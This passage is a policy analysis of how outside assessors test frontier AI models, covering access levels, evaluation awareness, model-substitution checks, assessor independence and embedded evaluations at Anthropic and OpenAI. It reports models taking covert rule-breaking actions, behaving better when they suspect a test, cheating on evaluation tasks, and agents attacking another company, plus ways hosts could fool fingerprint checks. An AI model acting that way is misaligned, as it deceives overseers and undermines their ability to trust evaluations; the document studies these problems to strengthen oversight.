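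Researchers disagree about what labels such as "grey-box" and "white-box" cover. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning requires at least de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box unless the assessor can also choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. An assessor's report is therefore more useful if it lists what the assessor could do. Fine-tuning is most relevant when customers can do it too, because the weights are public or the provider sells it as a service. Otherwise, the results indicate roughly how far someone with unusual access could change the model's behaviour.

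### Hidden reasoning and awareness of being tested

Some of the most informative numbers on deeper access concern evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave accordingly. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, black-box results will be too favourable. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper by Apollo Research and the auditing organisation AVERI, collects several experiments on evaluation awareness.

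In an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI, researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions, which roughly means that it broke a rule and hid this. When they removed reasoning in which the model speculated about being tested, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In the reverse experiment, they inserted such reasoning and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An assessor with only black-box access could not have run this experiment, and might have reported the lower rates without learning that the model's suspicion of being tested partly explained them.

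An assessor who can read the raw chain of thought will catch a model that writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview suggests that models leave many such suspicions unwritten. Anthropic compared contrasting sets of prompts to build probes, which are small programs that detect a concept in a model's activations. Using these probes with a tool that turns activations into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned its suspicions at a rate of only 0.8%. With another method for turning activations into text, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

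When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. This is fairly good evidence that awareness affects behaviour, at least in some models and some tests. Detecting awareness alone would not show this, and the tools used to detect it can misread activations.

Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. This conclusion is stronger than the experiments support, and Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends. Still, it seems a sensible working rule for anyone about to certify that a model is not deceptive. It matters much less when testing whether a model can solve chemistry problems, unless the model has a reason to do badly on purpose.

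### What only the provider knows

Assessors also need information they can't get by querying the model. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, how the provider deploys the model, the provider's internal evaluations, and safety mitigations.

An assessor may need to know what was in the training data to interpret a score. If the test questions were in it, a high score may reflect memorization. An assessor who knows that the provider removed texts on pathogens before training can check whether that worked, instead of treating a low biology score as a discovery. An assessor who has read the system prompt can also tell whether one of its instructions could explain the model's failure to answer.

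An assessor who can see a provider's internal evaluations can check whether the provider tested the model only with its safeguards on. Such tests make the model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Even a very small disclosure can help. For example, OpenAI once attested to METR that OpenAI's internal results did not contradict METR's findings. The attestation took OpenAI almost no effort, but METR had to trust that it was true.

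The usual weakness of background information is that the company under assessment selects it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out of a pilot with several companies, calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

Information and access can't fully replace each other. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor would be very hard to find through black-box access even if the assessor had the complete training data. They also think extra documents are of little use to assessors who have no time to read them.

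An assessor can learn a lot from records about what a model did, but much less about what it would have done in other circumstances. When METR investigated the July incident, OpenAI gave it records of what the agents had done and two days on the premises, then invited it back twice for more data and experiments. But METR could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. Some readers objected that this kept METR from rerunning the events with one condition changed to find out what had caused them.

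### Graded access levels

"Access" can mean so many things that standard packages are helpful. Charnock and colleagues propose three and match them to the three standards the Code uses to define "appropriate".

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
| Model access | API, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, snapshots from training, classifiers that assessors can switch off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom loss functions, full access to classifiers |
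| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work | Adds detailed evaluation methods and deployment settings | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Release decisions that depend on the result |
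| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Level 1, the lowest, gives assessors far more access than an ordinary account does, and more than leading assessors get under some arrangements. METR, for example, had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half of what Level 1 requires. Charnock and colleagues still think providers could clearly offer Level 2 today, because API access, confidentiality agreements and similar measures can contain the risks. They designed the levels with pre-release testing in mind. Their classification may be out of date in places because it relies on public information about what providers had allowed.

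Apollo Research's May 2026 proposal is more demanding. For tests concerning loss of control, its minimum includes raw chain of thought, model versions with reduced mitigations, fine-tuning and activations. These come from all three levels of access, so Apollo treats as a minimum what Charnock and colleagues had called beyond the state of the art four months earlier. The disagreement partly reflects what is being tested, because evaluation awareness threatens tests for deception more than most others.

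Apollo also proposes parity, under which outside assessors get access equivalent to what the provider's own testers relied on, unless the provider can show that the assessors don't need it. For example, a provider that suppresses a model's evaluation awareness in its own tests would let outsiders do the same. Parity keeps up with new methods without changes to the rules. On its own, however, it would reward a provider for testing less, because outsiders could then claim less access. This is a good reason to combine parity with a fixed minimum, as Apollo does.

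*Frontier AI Auditing*, AVERI's founding framework, grades the audit instead of the access. It defines four AI Assurance Levels and argues that credible audits depend on deep and secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### Checking that the tested model is the public one

All of this assumes that the assessor tests the right model, which is often uncertain before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that AISI received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model in September 2025, and that Apollo also tested a snapshot. The testers sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce on the snapshots and the final versions. This is reasonable, but it leaves the comparison to the provider. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*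 proposes that companies submit models to outside auditors at least a week before release, but calls it "a nontrivial problem" to verify that the submitted and released versions match.

Even after a model's release, an assessor can be given a different model from the one named. The best-documented case involves Llama, a family of models whose weights Meta publishes and which various companies host. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who audited Llama endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) and found that a third deviated from the published weights. They collected answers from each endpoint and from the published weights, then tested statistically whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

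Such a deviation is not necessarily fraud, because a host may compress the weights to save money (quantisation), which can subtly change the answers. The result shows that a model's name is weak evidence of what an endpoint serves, but it does not show that developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic swap their own models.

Outsiders have no reference weights for a closed model, but they can compare the endpoint that the provider gave them with an ordinary customer's account, and newer methods make this cheap. *One Token Is Enough* uses the fact that models don't answer randomly when asked for a random number. Each model favours particular numbers, so the distribution of its one-token answers works like a fingerprint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) similarly repeats simple questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

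Suppose an assessor asks a model for a number from 1 to 10, 500 times through a customer's account and 500 times through the assessor's endpoint. The customer's account returns 7 in 60% of tries and the assessor's endpoint in 45%. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, so something differs between the two. The assessor still has to find the cause, which could be the weights, the system prompt or a setting that controls randomness.

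A dishonest provider or host could get around such checks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines hosts that substitute another model for only some requests, or that recognise benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to catch quantised, fine-tuned and replaced models, but according to *One Token Is Enough* it assumes access to log-probabilities. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which model it is running, although this reduces performance and providers would have to adopt it.

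Assessors who buy access from resellers should be especially careful, because they may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", indirect services that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. An assessor who lost an account with the provider might be tempted to use one.

Fingerprints are of limited use for the helpful-only version. It should answer differently from the public one, so a difference doesn't prove that the two fail to correspond in other respects, and the assessor mostly has to accept the provider's word that they do. For the ordinary version, it makes sense to compare fingerprints at the start and end of a test and to publish the dates.

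### Access without sound methods

The title of a September 2026 article from the think tank Brookings, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, states the main objection to putting so much weight on access. Brookings asks how to ensure that results are useful now that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators in. The worry is widespread, and in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

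METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the objection well. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Although METR had unusually deep access, its time-horizon estimates varied more than twentyfold depending on how it scored the cheating, and more access would not have shown which scoring rule was right.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as scientific experiments and recommends asking what each one actually measured and which claims that supports, as researchers do with any paper. For instance, a test in which a model answers exam questions about viruses measures knowledge. Concluding that the model would help an amateur make a virus requires further evidence about laboratory skills and about what the amateur could find without the model. According to UK AISI's summary,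 an international network of government institutes agrees that evaluators need to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test.

Assessment methods can also fail when the provider can see them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that results are hard to trust when evaluators have too little privacy from the provider. Google DeepMind has begun to pilot "double-blind" evaluations in secure environments. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present these as a way to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

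The objection is correct, but it doesn't weaken the case for access much, because good methods often require access. Whatever scoring rule the assessor in the first example chooses, they can't learn whether the model would have solved the 60 tasks it refused. Apollo's experiment on o3 depended on being able to edit the model's reasoning. The objection is a reason not to judge a provider by how much access it grants, and not to treat a report as reliable just because the assessor spent a month inside the company.

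### Which restrictions an assessment can tolerate

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, however limited the assessor's access was. Limits on access make it much harder to show that the model can't, because each restriction is another possible reason it failed.

| Claim | Access that matters most | Restrictions that do little harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Any access through which it succeeds | Almost all |
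| The model can't do it | Helpful-only version, chain of thought, time to improve the test, ideally fine-tuning | No copy of the weights |
| Customers are unlikely to get it to do so | The public version with its filters on, permission to attack them, many requests | No activations or gradients |
| It fails less than once in 10,000 uses | About 30,000 realistic trials | No helpful-only version |
| It behaves well when it doesn't suspect a test | Chain of thought, activations, a way to suppress evaluation awareness | No copy of the weights |

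A ban on copying the weights does little harm to any of these assessments if the assessor can run the necessary procedures on the provider's computers. Testing on the provider's premises is also acceptable if it lasts long enough. An assessor can work within a low request limit when searching for a single striking failure, but not when estimating how often failures occur.

Withholding the helpful-only version of a model is probably the most damaging restriction for tests of dangerous abilities, because assessors can't make up for it with more money or time. For tests of deception, lack of access to activations may soon be just as serious if models continue to detect tests with no mention of it in their outputs.

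Assessors who know about restrictions can work around many of them, or at least allow for them in their conclusions. Readers need the same information, so Casper and colleagues want assessors to disclose the access they had and the methods they used. For example, a model that solved 30% of dangerous tasks but refused 60% may be more capable than one that solved 30% after trying them all.

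## Who counts as an independent assessor and who chooses them

An assessor with excellent access can still be too lenient with a provider, perhaps because it hopes for another contract or because its staff have friends there. Nearly all outside assessors call themselves independent, but an assessor can be independent in one way and not in another. For example, it might refuse all payment and still need the provider's permission to publish.

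### What independence consists of

Five questions cover most of it:

- Does the provider own or govern the assessor, or does the assessor hold shares in the provider?
- Who pays for the assessment, and could the payment depend on the result?
- Does the assessor do other business with the provider?
- Who decides what to test?
- Who has the last word on the published text?

Ownership is the easiest tie to check, and few people disagree about it. Anthropic itself holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate. Cases that fall just short of ownership are harder. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, as one of its outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report from The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned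 it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but an assessor that the provider might one day buy still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Payment varies more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor may still hope for another contract, which can depend on the results. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but accepts free tokens, which can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars but can't be used to pay salaries.

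According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay the firm that evaluates it, and that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also benefits when its clients trust AI models, because it is a consultancy that helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Readers will reasonably want to see the evidence behind a favourable finding, although these interests don't make Accenture's findings wrong.

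An assessor that chooses its own questions can investigate subjects the provider would rather it didn't. In practice, the assessor and provider usually negotiate the subject, and the assessor gets some freedom within it.

The developer's control over what an assessor publishes matters most to readers. OpenAI's 2025 page includes excerpts from its contracts for pre-release testing, which required assessors to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Another excerpt exempted non-commercial research on the generally available version from confidentiality. So an assessor under contract with OpenAI could write much more freely about a released model than about an unreleased one.

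The five questions don't cover friendships between assessors and company staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, based partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. The comparison is fair, though few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked with each other. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, which seems to me the stronger argument.

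### What the Code and the evaluators require

The second draft's 30-day deadline would have let assessors apply without waiting for an invitation. The final Code has no such deadline. It defines an independent external evaluator as one that does not depend on the signatory for finance, operations or management, and whose conclusions the signatory does not control.

Appendix 3.5 of the final Code adds qualifications for the evaluators who take part in formal model evaluations. They must have significant expertise in the risk being evaluated, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. A signatory can look for them by publishing a call that stays open for 20 business days. For access after release, the signatory sets the criteria under Measure 3.5 and must publish them.

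Evaluators proposed stricter terms of their own in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum dated 18 September. Its more than 100 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a provider, but most of its conditions would make sense for any assessor. The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for the terms of outside evaluations.

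| | Final Code | AI Evaluator Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No management dependence on the signatory | The provider does not own or govern the assessor |
| Payment | No financial dependence | No payment or reward that depends on the findings |
| Other business | No separate rule | No other significant commercial business with the provider |
| Conclusions and text | Free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions | Full editorial control, subject to limited redaction |
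| Expertise | In the risk and in model evaluation, for formal evaluations | Deep technical expertise in the risk area |
| Number of assessors | "Adequate" for access after release | Several organisations across the main risk areas |
| Unwelcome findings | Protection from retaliation, on conditions | Protection from retaliation, and funding that continues |

The Code's test of financial dependence is in one way stricter than the Forum's rule on contingent payment. A small non-profit that got most of its income from one provider, at a flat rate, would meet the Forum's rule but probably fail the Code's test. The Forum deals better with conflicts of interest that fall short of dependence. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it would probably count as independent under the Code, but it would meet the Forum's condition only if its other dealings with Anthropic were insignificant.

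The letter also asks for access equivalent to that of the provider's own highly privileged employees. Several signatories lead or work for organisations that would receive this access, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the letter would also bar them from some profitable work and require them to disclose their methods and the terms they had accepted.

### When the provider picks its own assessor

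A provider that chooses its assessor can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose ten competent assessors would each estimate a risk, and their estimates are normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation *s*. If the provider could predict the estimates perfectly and hired the assessor with the lowest one, the published figure would be about 1.5*s* too low on average. If its predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 with the real estimates, the figure would still be about 0.8*s* too low on average. An outsider who checked the chosen assessor's work would find nothing wrong with it.

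The Code relies on published criteria, which make an arbitrary refusal easier to spot because a rejected applicant can ask which criterion it failed. But criteria such as "relevant expertise" leave room for judgement, and the provider would still choose among the applicants who met them.

Under accreditation, someone other than the provider decides which assessors are qualified. The Commission's planned system for scoring evaluators is a step towards this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* describes some American proposals to create independent verification organisations, which could certify models against specific claims or requirements. Accreditation should keep out incompetent assessors and those with obvious conflicts of interest. But it doesn't remove the bias in the example above, because all ten assessors there were competent.

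Hiring several assessors helps less if the provider picks them all. In the same example, the average of the three lowest estimates would still be about 1.1*s* too low. The Forum's letter partly addresses this by asking providers to let assessors publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff, which would at least let readers see the spread.

The more thorough remedy is for a public body to choose the assessor. Drawing one at random from a list of qualified assessors would remove the bias from selection. The public body could also pay assessors, from taxes or a levy on providers, so that they could publish damaging findings without worrying about their next contract. Anthropic has compared its own arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison leaves out that bank examiners are effective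 because they answer to a public authority and the bank can't remove them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

Public rules can also fail. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much. A public body that chose excellent assessors but gave them a trivial question would also achieve little.

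### Embedded evaluation is a different kind of access

An assessor with access to a deployed model tests the finished product. An embedded evaluator can also see how the company trains its models, uses them internally and decides whether to release them. Assessors can answer different questions with each kind of access, although the public debate in autumn 2026 often conflated the two.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked another AI company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that such tests fall short because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor, and because many risks depend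 on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does and how staff respond to an alarm. Testing a model, even a helpful-only version with its full chain of thought, won't show an assessor whether anybody reads the alarms.

Hardly anyone else can repeat an embedded evaluation, while most tests of public models can be repeated. If AISI reports that a released model can break into a simulated network, other researchers can at least try something similar, but they can't do that when METR reports what it saw in Anthropic's internal data. There are also few embedded places. The Forum's letter itself describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers, so admitting a handful of embedded evaluators does not by itself fulfil Measure 3.5.

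### METR at Anthropic

METR's long stay at Anthropic started before either announced it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

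On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. Who decides matters because a category such as "commercially sensitive" could cover most of what an embedded evaluator learns. The Forum's letter would allow redaction only to protect a few critical interests and only for a limited time, but it does not specify who should judge whether a passage qualifies.

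### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic's pledge with a similar one on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest announced stay, in which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it has happened when OpenAI used its models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed to provide selected released and unreleased models, earlier versions from training, relevant training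 data, monitoring records, and researchers who can explain them. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will work on OpenAI's premises for six weeks, starting in early December, to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). They will have access to a handful of models with raw chain of thought, at least one of them internal-only, as well as selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the individual staff members. OpenAI also decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what it was refused. Transluce can appeal a disagreement to OpenAI's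 executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

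Goodfire's role is the least like an assessor's. Its researchers will analyse the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. There is nothing wrong with a company hiring experts to improve its models, but their work shouldn't count for much as outside scrutiny.

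#### Who controls what gets published

Publication terms have become more generous to assessors since 2025, as the table shows, but every provider keeps some control over the evidence.

| Arrangement | What the provider can do to the text | What the assessor can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Approve or refuse publication in writing | Little without approval, since the contract's terms were confidential too |
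| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
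| Transluce at OpenAI | Request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most awkward of these terms, because Transluce gets to study at least one such model and the case for embedding evaluators rests largely on risks that arise before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on an unreleased one, the public would learn only about the released models. The board's committee would see both results, but it is OpenAI's own oversight body.

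#### What assessors may do with staff conversations

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless Apollo can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's records and report any it found without relying on the engineer. If the records were missing or unclear, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. The rule has a sensible basis, since employees can be mistaken and an offhand remark isn't evidence of what a company does. But it also gives the company a say over the kind of information that is hardest to get from documents. If OpenAI refused, what readers learned would depend largely on how specific Apollo was allowed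 to be about the refusal. They would learn a lot from "OpenAI declined to confirm whether the monitor ran in October" but almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation."

OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may talk to the assessors. NPR reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees worried about safety, who might most want to speak privately, therefore couldn't talk to the assessors without the company knowing.

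Companies need rules about confidential information, and well-meaning employees can break them. Clear written rules about what staff may say would help, and OpenAI's November protocols cover employee discussions. In its letter, the Forum goes further and asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

#### Did OpenAI keep Altman's pledge?

Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce, which negotiated the terms and has an incentive to describe them favorably, writes that its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack. Mowshowitz takes a similar view but welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible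 partners. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a claim Mowshowitz considers plausible.

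The critics are right about the pledge, because no ordinary employee needs the company's permission before talking to a colleague about work. OpenAI's defence justifies starting with a limited pilot, but not having promised something else in September. Narrow access may still be enough for an assessor to test a particular claim, if it includes the right records. METR can probably learn a good deal about one training run without reading Slack, but it would be much less likely to come across a problem that nobody had thought to include in its scope.

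### What readers learn when evidence stays private

Two METR publications from autumn 2026 give some idea of how much a trusted assessor can tell the public without showing its evidence. In August, Anthropic wrote public and internal versions of a risk report. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed whether the internal version supported Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July. The reviewers worked from that document alone and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

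METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

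That last finding is very useful to outsiders, because anyone who had read only the public report would have overrated the monitoring. METR's review corrects this without revealing the examples. But readers can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is than the public report suggests, or whether METR read too much into a few bad cases.

Anthropic withheld more from the second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table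 showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Despite the redactions, readers could examine part of the argument. Bot Mutiny reports that METR measured the speed-up with Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, on which scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. But readers cannot see most of the interviews and internal data that persuaded METR to settle on "about twice". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its absence more of a problem, because a second opinion would help most with ambiguous evidence.

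The assessment exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and internal statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the internal version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the internal version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but readers would hardly have guessed how close to two Anthropic thought the factor was. The terms also allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*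 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A committee of the British House of Commons then sought the redacted material, and its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The answer is candid, but it shows that the arrangement is still far from bank supervision. Legislators who want to know whether AI is speeding up its own development have to trust an assessor that the company admitted, using evidence it selected for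 release.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but thinks outsiders shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If assessors had to show how they reached their conclusions, outsiders could evaluate them, and a company would struggle to hide that it had hired an overly friendly one. Publishing the evidence would also reduce the bias from selection, since readers could use it to make their own estimates.

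The usual objection is that publishing some evidence would be dangerous or would give away valuable information. Details of how to train models faster would help competitors, which is a commercial concern and, for anyone who fears a race between AI companies, also a safety concern. A public body with security-cleared staff could read such evidence without publishing it. Tests of deployed models avoid much of the problem, because the assessor produces most of the evidence and can often show it to anyone.

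### Whether companies act on what assessors find

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, is the largest attempt so far to check whether anyone acts on independent findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk.

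For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly connected it with the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

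The share of warnings that companies ignored is probably lower than 86%, perhaps by a lot, because a provider that quietly fixed a flaw, or fixed it in the next model without crediting whoever found it, would count as not having responded. Providers sometimes have good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a new filter in detail may help people get around it. Casper also signed the Forum's letter and has long argued for deeper outside access, so the criteria deserve a close look. Still, companies that routinely acted on outside findings would have an interest in announcing it, and they did so for only 25 of the 179.

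The Belfer researchers compare evaluation organisations with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and conclude that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. The Code provides a little of this, since outside findings feed into a signatory's monitoring after release. But Measure 3.5 does not appear to require the signatory to answer an assessor publicly, so an assessor who reported a serious flaw might have to test the model again to learn whether the provider had fixed it.

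## The rules of engagement for testing and publishing

Ordinary terms of service often forbid what assessors do, such as trying to make a model write malware. Rules of engagement are conditions, set before a test, on what the assessor may do, which systems it may test, and how it must handle the findings. Measure 3.5 of the Code protects assessors only if they meet five conditions, which amount to a minimal set of such rules, though the Measure doesn't use the term.

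### What security testers mean by the term

In the military, "rules of engagement" are instructions on when soldiers may use force, and computer security borrowed the phrase for authorised attacks. NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as detailed guidelines and constraints on a security test. The parties agree on these rules before the test starts, and the rules authorise testers to carry out defined activities without further permission.

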